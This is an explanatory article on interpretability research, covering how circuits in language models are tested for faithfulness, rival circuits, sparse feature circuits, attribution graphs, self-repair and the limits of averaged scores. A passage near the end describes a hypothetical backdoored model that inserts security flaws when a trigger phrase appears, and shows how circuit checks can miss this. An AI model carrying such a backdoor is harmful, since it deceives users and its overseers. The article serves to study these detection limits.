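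Shi and colleagues applied the tests to four circuits found in trained models and two in compiled Tracr models, whose correct circuits are known. The Tracr circuits passed all three of the ideal tests. The others had mixed results:

| Test | Induction | IOI | Later year | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
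| Sufficiency, with the size of the random circuits as a share of the model | Pass at 30% | Pass at 90% | Pass at 90% | Pass at 30% |
| Partial necessity, random circuits from outside | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Partial necessity, random circuits from the whole model | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The paper is inconsistent about whether the docstring circuit is minimal. The main results list it as minimal, but an appendix lists only the induction and Tracr circuits as minimal, and reports that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges matter more than random ones. The later-year and IOI circuits fail minimality more clearly. The researchers could remove about half of the edges from the later-year circuit, and about a fifth from the IOI circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

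### What passing or failing means

The equivalence test measures how often the circuit outscores the model, not by how much. The IOI circuit outscored the model on 24% of prompts, and the other three did so on 3–10%. A circuit that fell 1% short on every prompt would also fail, while one that doubled the model's score on half the prompts and scored zero on the rest would pass. The test does not work for a perfect copy of the model, because the copy would never outscore the original. Shi and colleagues therefore counted the Tracr circuits as passes without applying the test.

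Passing the independence test is weak evidence, because a circuit can also pass when there is too little data to detect dependence. The measured dependence rounds to 0.001 for the induction, IOI and docstring circuits, yet the induction circuit passed with a p-value of 0.67 and the other two failed with p-values of 0.01. The induction dataset has only 40 text sequences, so its test may have been less sensitive. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often these tests miss a real difference.

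The sufficiency test may be quite easy to pass, even when the random circuits contain 90% of the model. Suppose that a task requires 50 specific edges and that a random circuit includes each edge with a probability of 90%. The chance that it includes all 50 is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so almost every random circuit would lack at least one required edge. Beating such circuits shows that the proposed one is not an arbitrary selection, but a circuit with many useless edges or several missing backups could also beat them.

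In the partial necessity test on IOI and the later-year task, resampling the proposed circuit unexpectedly did more damage than resampling the entire model. This did not happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality, since the damage partly depends on the prompts that supply the replacements.

### Many perfect circuits in one small network

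Random circuits are a weak comparison because hardly any of them work. It is harder to find out whether a different circuit could do as well as the proposed one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did so in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for networks small enough to test every possible circuit.

One of their networks computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers ran every possible circuit with all other neurons and connections removed, and called a circuit perfect if it gave the right output on all the test data. They found 85 perfect circuits.

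They then looked for interpretations of each circuit. An interpretation assigns every neuron a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that is consistent with the neuron's activations. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. Each pair of a circuit and an interpretation is a different account of how the same network computes XOR.

Some of these accounts barely differ. In a circuit whose interpretations the paper lists in full, one neuron can count as computing either "first input or second input" or just "first input". The two operations differ only when the first input is false and the second is true, which never happens given the operations assigned to the preceding neurons. The number of interpretations therefore exaggerates how much the explanations disagree, but the 85 circuits are different sets of neurons and connections.

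The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, although they searched only for circuits that left out at least 30% of the network. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network to compute several operations at once reduced the number, up to four operations. This gives some reason to think that a model with many tasks has fewer alternative explanations.

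The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Combining any of these with the whole first part of the network gives a valid circuit for the full task, so the full network has at least 3,209 valid circuits. However, these circuits differ only in their last few neurons, so they provide little evidence of how different two circuits for the whole network could be.

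### Rival circuits in language models

Researchers cannot list every circuit in a language model, but they can look for two different faithful ones. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls a circuit faithful if its performance is within a chosen tolerance of the full model's. Circuits are non-unique if two different ones meet this standard, and strongly non-unique if the two also have little overlap, measured as the number of edges they share divided by the number of distinct edges in the two combined. Ordinary non-uniqueness is easy to satisfy, since adding one irrelevant edge to a faithful circuit produces another. Strong non-uniqueness is a more serious problem for anyone who claims to have found the circuit for a task.

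Different search methods often return circuits with little overlap. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared EAP-IG with another method, RelP. For the same task, their circuits had an average overlap of 0.23 when the nodes were components and 0.16 when they were neurons. Two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56, so the choice of method affected the components more than the choice of task did. Low overlap does not prove that both circuits were faithful. The faithfulness score is also unreliable for choosing between them, because it can be higher for the circuit that reproduces less of the model's behaviour.

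*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of the small group of neurons in a real model that a study would report as responsible for an answer. This search often finds alternative sets of neurons when the model is uncertain about a question and fewer when it is confident, so a small set can be close to unique for some questions but not for others.

Two rival circuits with little overlap may also each describe something the model does. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites evidence that Llama-2 7B has several parallel pathways that write the same answer while the model reasons step by step. In that case, it would be a mistake to present either circuit as the whole mechanism.

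### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic view that an explanation need not be unique. On this view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control the model, and several explanations may do this equally well. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers state what an explanation is for, so that others can judge whether it succeeds.

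Researchers who want a single explanation need stricter criteria. In these experiments, choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the whole network, including a causal justification for every part it leaves out.

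The pragmatic reply is convincing when the purpose requires only what the faithfulness test measures. If someone wants a smaller network that computes XOR, any of the 85 circuits will do. But circuits that give the same outputs when run alone can lead to different predictions about the effects of changing the model. In the invented model that runs circuits C1 and C2 in parallel, someone who wants to disable the behaviour has to know about both.

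## Circuits built from learned features, with an explicit error term

The circuits discussed so far consist of the model's own parts, such as attention heads, MLPs and neurons. A single head or neuron often does several unrelated jobs, so even a faithful circuit can be hard to understand. Some researchers therefore rewrite the model's activations in terms of learned features, many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as a plural noun. The rewriting is inexact, and the part of the activations it misses becomes a node in the circuit.

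### Features and error nodes

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rebuild an activation from a large dictionary of features, using only a few of them at a time. Marks and colleagues write an activation x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a feature's direction, and each f is how strongly that feature is active, which is zero for most features on any given input. The term b is the same for every input, and the error term ε is the difference between x and the rest of the sum. If x is (5, 3) and the features and b add up to (4.7, 2.5), ε is (0.3, 0.5). Including ε makes the equation exact for every input, so the rewritten model behaves as before.

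A transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output from a sparse set of features. Its error is the difference between the predicted and real outputs. Transcoders make it easier to trace how one feature affects another, because the path no longer runs through the MLP's neurons.

Researchers testing a feature circuit must decide whether to include the error nodes. If they do, the faithfulness score includes the effect of computation that nobody has explained. Because the error nodes are explicit in the graph, researchers can also remove them and use the drop in the score to measure how much the circuit relied on this part of what the explanation leaves out.

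### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues searched two open models, Pythia-70M and the much larger Gemma-2-2B, for circuits for four kinds of subject–verb agreement. These ranged from simple sentences to ones such as "The athlete that the managers like", where another noun separates the subject from its verb. Each node is a feature or an error term, and they kept the nodes whose estimated effect exceeded a threshold. They then mean-ablated the other nodes and computed the normalised ratio on new sentences.

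| Nodes needed for about half of the performance | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Features and error nodes | 100 | 500 |
| Neurons | 1,500 | 50,000 |

This comparison makes the feature circuits look better than they should, because an error node counts as one node but has as many dimensions as the activation it belongs to, which is 512 in Pythia-70M. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this and tested the circuits without their error nodes. Removing the errors for attention and MLP outputs did limited damage, but removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the highest score that any circuit could reach, probably because an error in the residual stream can affect information from many components at once.

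The completeness test gives a more favourable result. The researchers ablated the circuit and measured the faithfulness of the rest of the model, which should be close to zero. Ablating only a few features eliminated the model's performance, even with every error node intact. The error nodes therefore can't do the task without these features, although the circuit works much worse without the residual-stream errors.

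Marks and colleagues also excluded the first third of each circuit from the scores, because early features often detect particular words and the test sentences contained different words from those used to find the circuit. A circuit might lack the feature for a noun that appears only in the test. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, explain that excluding the first third means keeping every feature in the early layers, whether or not it passed the threshold. The percentage therefore describes how well the later features work when they receive intact input, and the stated circuit size leaves out much of what was running.

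The circuits that Marks and colleagues interpret in detail are smaller than those in the table. To limit the number of features they had to label by hand, they chose a threshold that gave a faithfulness just above 0.2. For subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, the circuits have 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, and each has a faithfulness of 0.21, meaning that it recovers about a fifth of the performance. In both circuits, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs, while others carry this information past the end of the clause.

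### A faithfulness of 3.48

Hanna and Mueller used the same approach to study garden path sentences, which at first suggest the wrong structure. If a comma follows "After the politician signed the bill", the bill is what was signed, as most people expect, but if "was" follows, the bill is the subject of a new clause. "The guitarist knew the song" is similarly ambiguous, since either a full stop or "was" can follow it. They took 24 sentences of each type and looked for features that affect which continuation the model assigns a higher probability.

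| Model | Sentence type | Features in the circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | "The guitarist knew the song" | 155 | 0.20 |
| Pythia-70m | "After the politician signed the bill" | 65 | 3.48 |
| Gemma-2-2b | "The guitarist knew the song" | 179 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-2-2b | "After the politician signed the bill" | 182 | 0.23 |

Hanna and Mueller treat any score far from 1 as a sign that the circuit is missing important features. They consider 0.20 comparable to the scores for subject–verb agreement, and they attribute the score of 0.07 to Gemma's size, since a larger model probably spreads the task over more features. They think the circuit that scored 3.48 lacks many of the features that promote the expected reading. When they lowered the threshold, the score moved slowly and unevenly towards 1. A score close to 1 required many hundreds of features in Pythia and thousands in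 Gemma, too many to label by hand.

Their explanation of the 3.48 has a further implication. On the politician sentences, Pythia itself prefers the expected reading. A circuit that lacks features promoting this reading should prefer it less than the full model does. This can give a score above 1 only if the empty circuit prefers the expected reading even more strongly than the full model. For example, suppose the logit of "was" minus the logit of the comma is −3 for the empty circuit, −2 for the full model and 0.48 for the circuit:

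(0.48 + 3) / (−2 + 3) = 3.48

In this invented case, the circuit prefers the opposite reading from the model it is meant to explain.

The averaging could also be responsible. Hanna and Mueller computed a ratio for each sentence and then averaged the ratios, so a single sentence can dominate the result. If 23 sentences scored 0.5 and one scored 72, the average would be 3.48.

Two other choices make these values hard to compare with those for subject–verb agreement. Hanna and Mueller kept fewer of Pythia's early layers intact and used zero ablation. They argue that zero is a less arbitrary value for a feature than for a neuron or a head, because a feature is active only when it makes part of the activation differ from its average.

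They do not claim to have found the whole mechanism. They asked whether the models use grammatical features and whether the models represent both readings at once, and they consider the most influential features sufficient to answer these questions. In Pythia, they switched on features that detect subjects and switched off those that detect objects, which reversed the model's preference on the politician sentences. Changing the same number of random features had no such effect. The result also held on a benchmark of almost 8,000 sentences of this type.

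The evidence is weaker for the Gemma circuit with a faithfulness of 0.07. The intervention made the less likely of the two continuations the more likely one, but gave it a probability of only 0.4%. The researchers think other words probably became more likely than either continuation.

### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) uses transcoders to explain a model's output on one prompt at a time. It studies an 18-layer research model and the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In its cross-layer transcoders, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active at each token, and the largest for Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active.

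To test how well the features can replace the MLPs, the researchers built a replacement model in which the transcoder produces every MLP output and the attention layers run as usual. The research model's replacement made the same top prediction as the original on 50% of prompts. The test used only prompts that the original answers correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, which has many easy predictions. The test is also demanding because an error in one layer changes the input to every later layer.

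For each prompt they study, the researchers then build a local replacement model. They add the error terms back and freeze the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the residual stream at their original values. This guarantees that the output matches the original model's exactly, so the match is no evidence that the features explain anything.

The attribution graph shows how the parts of this local model affect one another. Its nodes are active features, input tokens, error terms and possible outputs. Each edge gives one node's direct effect on another, and the effects on a feature add up to its total input. Error nodes have no incoming edges because the graph does not explain where they come from. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* builds such graphs for other models with trained transcoders.

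### The completeness and replacement scores

Since the output always matches, Ameisen and colleagues instead measure how much of the influence on it comes from error nodes. They take the absolute value of every edge, or set negative edges to zero, and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence on the output is the total strength of all paths between them. If A is the matrix of scaled edges, the influence of every node on every other is

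A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. From this, the researchers calculate two scores:

- **Replacement score:** the share of the influence on the output that goes all the way back to the input tokens rather than starting at an error node.
- **Completeness score:** the share of the nodes' inputs that does not come from error nodes, with more weight for nodes that influence the output more.

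Suppose that a token affects feature 1, which affects feature 2, which affects the output. Error nodes supply 30% of the input to feature 1, 20% of the input to feature 2 and 10% of the input to the output. The replacement score is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 50%. For the completeness score, the weights are 1 for the output, 0.9 for feature 2, and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for feature 1:

(1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.72 × 0.7) / (1 + 0.9 + 0.72) = 81%

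The replacement score is lower than the completeness score because an error anywhere along a path breaks the connection to the input. It therefore also depends on path length. If 80% of the input to every node were explained, a path of two steps would keep 64% of its influence and a path of four steps 41%. Cross-layer features shorten paths by merging similar features in successive layers. On one example prompt, they reduced the average length from 3.7 to 2.3. On another, the graph from the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, while ordinary transcoders, with a separate one for each layer, scored 0.78 and 0.37.

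However, the shorter graph may be less accurate. When completing an analogy about capitals, the model seems to have features for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph does not show this chain. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works this way, their graph misrepresents it, even though merging features helps raise the replacement score.

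Both scores are shares of influence within the graph, not faithfulness percentages. Researchers can calculate them without ablating anything, and they cannot exceed 100%. For example, if a feature adds 6 to the output and an error node subtracts 5, the output is 1. With absolute values, the feature has 55% of the influence. Ablating the error node would raise the output from 1 to 6, which is 600% as a plain ratio.

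Full graphs can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune them and count the removed nodes as errors. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, the completeness score fell gradually:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The published diagrams are simpler still, because the researchers group similar features by hand and leave out ones they consider uninteresting, such as features that detect a maths problem. They chose not to measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain.

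Error nodes can also dominate a graph. When a request for malware used scrambled capital letters, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

The graph also takes the attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why a head attends to one word instead of another, and the scores do not measure this gap. If an earlier sentence mentions "Aunt Sally" and the text ends with "Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but not to the fact that it followed "Aunt". In IOI, such a graph would not explain the effect of the S-inhibition heads, which change where other heads attend. Even an attribution graph with no error nodes could therefore omit the most important part of the mechanism.

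### Perturbation instead of ablation

Because the local replacement model might reach the right output by a different mechanism, Ameisen and colleagues check their graphs by perturbing the original model. They change a few features, often by reversing the sign of their activations, and see whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts. This tests particular connections while almost all of the model keeps running, including the parts nobody has explained. It therefore avoids feeding the circuit the many unusual values it receives in a faithfulness test, which removes almost everything else and measures what is left. However, it doesn't measure how much of the behaviour the circuit accounts for.

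One example is how Haiku adds 36 and 59. According to the graph, one pathway computes the last digit and another the approximate size of the answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, so only the last digit changed. Adding 9 to itself also gives a last digit of 8. But when they suppressed the features for a final 9, the model answered 91, not the 92 that adding 6 to itself would suggest. The results support separate pathways, but not a precise account of what happens when one of them is disrupted.

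In more systematic tests, the researchers compared the influence between pairs of features in the graph with the effect that ablating the earlier feature had on the later one. The rank correlation was 0.72. They then made the same perturbations in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew substantially over later layers, so the graphs are more reliable for nearby effects than for long chains.

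Predicted connections were easier to confirm in the individual case studies because the researchers usually perturbed several features together and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

### Models trained to have small circuits

An alternative is to train a model whose own parts are easier to interpret, so it needs no feature dictionary or error nodes. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, researchers at OpenAI force most of a transformer's weights to be zero. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

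They trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with an average loss of 0.15. An algorithm learns which nodes to keep, and the others stay fixed at their average over the training text. They measured a circuit's size by its number of edges, where an edge is a single nonzero weight.

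At any given loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another registers which kind it is, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the string. Ablating the circuits in the full models severely impaired performance.

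### What fixing the score solves

Circuit sizes are easier to compare when the circuits must reach the same score. If one model's circuit has 50 edges and recovers 70% of the model's performance, and another's has 200 edges and recovers 90%, it isn't clear which model has the simpler mechanism. The OpenAI researchers repeated the comparison at many target scores, so the 16-fold difference in size does not depend on the choice of 0.15.

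Reaching the target loss does not show how closely the circuit matches the full model. A loss of 0.15 means the circuit gives the right answer a typical probability of 86%, whatever the full model does. If a uniform guess between the two answers (loss 0.69) counts as zero recovery, the circuit recovers 80% of the loss when the full model's loss is 0.01 and 92% when it is 0.10. Pruning also selects for good performance rather than resemblance to the full model, so it favors removing any component that works against the right answer, as the negative name mover heads do in IOI.

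A correction after pruning makes the target easier to reach. Pruned circuits often have badly calibrated confidence, so the researchers rescale and shift their final logits to fit the task. They say it is unclear whether this is justified in general. Suppose a circuit always favours the correct answer over the only alternative by a logit difference of 0.5. Its loss is 0.47, well above the target. Multiplying its logits by 4 raises the difference to 2 and lowers the loss to 0.13, so the circuit passes although it supplied only a quarter of the final difference.

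Which circuits reach the target still depends on the ablation method and the prompts. The reported size also depends on the search method. Learned pruning found much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by estimated effect, but the researchers could still remove some of the remaining nodes by hand. A reported size is therefore an upper bound on the size of the smallest circuit that would reach the target. The main figure is a geometric mean over tasks, so circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges would average 100.

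The researchers acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. To test whether values with the same claimed meaning are interchangeable, they restricted every node in a circuit to two values. This worked for some tasks but not others. For example, the circuit for counting nested brackets has a node that needs three values because it distinguishes between no list, a simple list and a list within a list.

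The bracket circuit has better support from a prediction about the unpruned model. According to the researchers, the model estimates nesting depth by averaging an open-bracket signal over the whole text. A long list should dilute this signal and make the model close too few brackets. The unpruned model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This evidence does not depend on the target loss or the ablation method.

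These circuits explain models that the researchers trained for the purpose. Such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and the researchers do not expect the method to produce frontier models. They also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between the two sets of activations. When they changed the sparse model's node for the type of quotation mark and mapped that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other mark. They call these results preliminary. The maps are approximate, so applying a sparse circuit to an existing model reintroduces a reconstruction error.

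A small circuit also describes only what its weights do on the prompts for one task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes that the same weight can be part of many circuits and contribute differently to each. The study therefore looked for explanations of single weights, using OpenAI's sparse code model among others. It found them for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in ordinary models.

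## What the unexplained remainder can contain

The IOI circuit leaves a remainder of 13%, and the combined explanation of the parenthesis checker leaves 28%. It is tempting to read these figures as the share of the mechanism that nobody has found yet. But a gap between a circuit and the full model can arise in several ways, which call for different tests:

| Source of the gap | Example from an earlier case | Test that can reveal it |
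|---|---|---|
| Components missing from the circuit | Heads outside the IOI circuit that matter once parts of it are gone | Remove the same heads from circuit and model |
| A wrong account of what the included components compute | The claim that two heads in the parenthesis checker only compare the number of opening and closing parentheses | Causal scrubbing |
| Damage from the ablation itself | Replacement values that mislead later components | Repeat the test with other replacement values |
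| Different behaviour on a minority of inputs | IOI sentences about a kiss or a necklace | Score each input separately |

The 28% could include all of these, but the 13% cannot include errors in the account of what the heads compute, because Wang and colleagues' faithfulness test never uses that account. Any such errors would fall within the part counted as explained, so even a remainder of 0% would not rule them out.

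### Why the percentages do not add up

Even when missing components account for the whole gap, its size is a poor guide to how much is missing. Two hypothetical models, each with parts A and B, illustrate this. In the first, the parts only work together; for instance, A finds a name and B copies it. In the second, A supports the right answer and B opposes it.

| Parts left running | A and B only work together | A helps and B opposes |
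|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0% |
| A | 0% | 130% |
| B | 0% | −30% |
| A and B | 100% | 100% |

In the first model, a researcher who has found A has half the mechanism and a remainder of 100%. Adding B then raises the score from 0% to 100%, so B seems to do all the work. If the researcher had found B first, A would seem to do it all. The score belongs to the combination, which the interaction term measures:

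interaction = m(A and B) − m(A) − m(B) + m(neither)

This is 100% − 0% − 0% + 0% = 100% for the first model. It is −100% for a model in which either part is enough, like the one with two parallel circuits. Averaging each part's contribution over the two orders of discovery, as the Shapley value in game theory does, assigns 50% to each part of the first model, even though neither part can do half the task alone.

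The interaction is zero in the second model, so its percentages do add up, but they are still not shares of a whole, since one exceeds 100% and the other is negative. The remainder measures only the net effect of whatever is missing. The IOI circuit's gap of 0.46 could come from one missing head worth 0.46, or from helpful heads worth 2 and opposing heads worth 1.54. In the second case, if researchers added an opposing head worth 1 to the circuit, its logit difference would fall from 3.10 to 2.10 and the remainder would grow from 13% to 41%, even though the circuit had become more complete.

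### How much models repair themselves

Contributions also fail to add up because later components often compensate for an ablated one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured this self-repair in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a named athlete plays.

The researchers compared two quantities for each layer. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts and recompute all later layers. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large because the replacement also deprives later layers of information.

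On one prompt, ablating the attention block in layer 18 made the one in layer 20 contribute more, while the other attention blocks hardly changed. The late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, lowered it less once the ablation had reduced it. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so an ablation that would otherwise have lowered the logit by 1 point lowered it by about 0.3.

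Later layers also compensated predictably. At layer 23, a linear fit to the ablated block's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in their compensation, though this does not mean that they repaired 92% of the damage.

Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout causes self-repair in GPT-2 small. The DeepMind model also self-repairs but was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for the effect, although it may still contribute in GPT-2.

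Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads instead of whole layers, and used general text instead of factual prompts. They define

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3. Self-repair has been found in the later layers of several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens, ablating a head that had supported the correct token raised that token's logit.

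Some self-repair happens without any other component changing its output. Before converting the final vector into logits, the model divides it by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions count for more. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, of which the head supplies 0.5, and the smaller divisor scales everything up by 2%:

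1.02 × (15 − 0.5) − 15 = −0.21

The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda examined one head in a small Pythia model on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

This rescaling offset around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over heads in many layers. Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a rough indication. They had to cap each token's percentage between 0 and 100 before averaging, because the raw values were often extreme. Elsewhere in the paper, they give 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

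Other self-repair comes from neurons that normally oppose the ablated head. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron in the last MLP offset at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of the cases examined. Different neurons responded on different prompts.

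The effect of self-repair on a circuit's faithfulness depends on where the compensating components are. Suppose a head outside the circuit contributes 1 point, and other heads make up for 0.7 of that when it is ablated. If those other heads are inside the circuit, ablating the first head adds only 0.3 to the gap. If they are outside, the test ablates them too, so they cannot compensate. The final rescaling usually stays active in either case. The remainder can therefore be small even when components outside the circuit contribute substantially in the intact model.

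### What the negative heads do

The negative name mover heads in GPT-2 small also take part in self-repair. They are among the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, so they are not part of the unexplained 13%. But Wang and colleagues could only speculate about why a model would have heads that lower the score of the right answer.

In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied one of these two heads on ordinary web text. When a text reads "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because the word has just appeared. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. They call this copy suppression. In an IOI sentence, the name mover heads predict "Mary", which also appears earlier, so the head lowers the logit of "Mary". Copying is the right strategy in every IOI sentence, so the head only worsens predictions on this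 task, although it improves them on general text.

To measure how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, the researchers removed everything else the head does. At each position, they kept only what it reads from certain earlier tokens, namely the 5% that the model was predicting most strongly as the next word. From this, they kept only the part that lowers the logit of the token in question, and they mean-ablated the rest. They then compared the model's output with its output when they mean-ablated the head's entire direct effect:

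effect explained = 1 − KL(only copy suppression kept) / KL(head ablated) = 76.9%

Both KL divergences measure the distance from the full model's predictions. Restricting only what the head writes retained 81.1% of its effect, and restricting only which tokens it reads from retained 95.2%. The separate losses of 18.9 and 4.8 points add up to 23.7, close to the 23.1 points lost when both restrictions were applied, so the two restrictions seem to interact only slightly.

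The test uses the head's real attention weights, so it does not check whether the explanation predicts how strongly the head will act on a particular text. McDougall and colleagues say they cannot explain that strength precisely. They also leave open why training produces such heads, but they discuss three theories, including Wang and colleagues' guess that the heads prevent overconfidence.

The 76.9% is a share of one head's effect on web text, so it cannot be subtracted from any remainder for IOI. For IOI, the researchers ablated the three name mover heads and measured how the direct contribution of every later head changed. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total self-repair, because they had less copying to suppress. The backup heads use a different mechanism, attending less to a name while the name movers are copying it and more once the name movers are ablated.

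### A circuit that fails on 1% of inputs

About half of the suppression head's benefit to GPT-2 small's loss comes from 5% of predictions. When behaviour is this concentrated, a circuit can have a high average score and still miss an important part of it.

Suppose that a full model has a logit difference of 4 on each of 1,000 prompts, and compare two circuits:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
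| Logit difference on 990 prompts | 3.92 | 4 |
| Logit difference on the other 10 | 3.92 | −4 |
| Average | 3.92 | 3.92 |
| Faithfulness percentage | 98% | 98% |
| Agreement with the model's answers | 100% | 99% |

Two circuits can have the same faithfulness percentage but fail in different ways. Circuit A might be slightly too weak on every prompt, while circuit B matches the model exactly on 99% of prompts and gives the opposite answer on the rest. Their rates of answer agreement with the model would differ by only one percentage point, and B's rate would not show whether its failures are scattered or share a cause. The published IOI circuit agreed with the model on 99% of held-out answers in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, and that figure also leaves open whether the disagreements share a cause.

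Whether the 1% matters depends on what the circuit is for. If someone wants a smaller model for routine use and can tolerate an occasional mistake, circuit B may be good enough. But at a million uses a day, it would make 10,000 mistakes daily. Someone who can choose the inputs and knows which ones cause failures could make B fail every time.

The unexplained 1% matters most when researchers are looking for a rare behaviour. A model might write safe code unless the request contains a certain phrase, in which case it inserts a security flaw. If 1% of the test requests contain the phrase, a circuit that always writes safe code agrees with the model 99% of the time but contains none of the mechanism that produces the flaw. If the phrase appears in only one request in 10,000, the agreement rises to 99.99%. Searching for the inputs where the circuit and the model disagree most can help, but only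 if the search can try inputs that contain the phrase.

### Lost performance as training compute

Average loss on ordinary text has a similar weakness, because most words are fairly easy to predict and rare skills affect only a few of them. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) looked for a more informative way to express such losses in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream, five sixths of the way through the model. They then replaced the stream at that layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text.

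Gao and colleagues replaced activations in GPT-4 with a reconstruction of them. The reconstruction recovered 98.2% of the loss, with zero ablation as the 0% point. They give this figure only in a footnote, because even a poor reconstruction scores well on that scale. They instead report that GPT-4 with the reconstruction had the same loss as a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

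A researcher can convert an altered model's loss into an equivalent amount of training compute because loss falls in a regular way as training compute increases. The researcher fits a curve to the losses of models trained with different amounts of compute, then finds the point on the curve that matches the altered model's loss.

The curve is usually very flat. Suppose that loss is proportional to compute^(−0.05), the full model has a loss of 2, and zero ablation gives a loss of 12. A model with a tenth of the compute then has a loss of 2 × 10^0.05 = 2.24:

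| Training compute | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 | 100% |
| 10% | 2.24 | 97.6% |
| 1% | 2.52 | 94.8% |
| 0.1% | 2.83 | 91.7% |

In this invented example, each tenfold cut in training compute lowers the share of loss recovered by only about 3 percentage points. A model trained with a thousandth of the compute would still recover more than 90% of the loss.

A small increase in loss can also conceal the disappearance of a whole skill. Suppose that 1% of the words in a text depend on arithmetic, and that the model's probability for the right word in those places falls from 90% to 10%. The average loss rises by

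0.01 × ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 0.022

On the scale of the table, this is a drop of about 0.2 percentage points, although the model can no longer do arithmetic reliably.

Two models can have the same loss and make different mistakes, so the 10% figure does not mean that GPT-4 with the reconstruction behaves like a smaller model. The figure describes the error from reconstructing one layer, so it does not measure how well anyone understands GPT-4. It also cannot be applied to the IOI circuit, because converting the 13% into an equivalent amount of compute would require a separate curve of IOI performance against training compute.

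### Are faithful explanations feasible?

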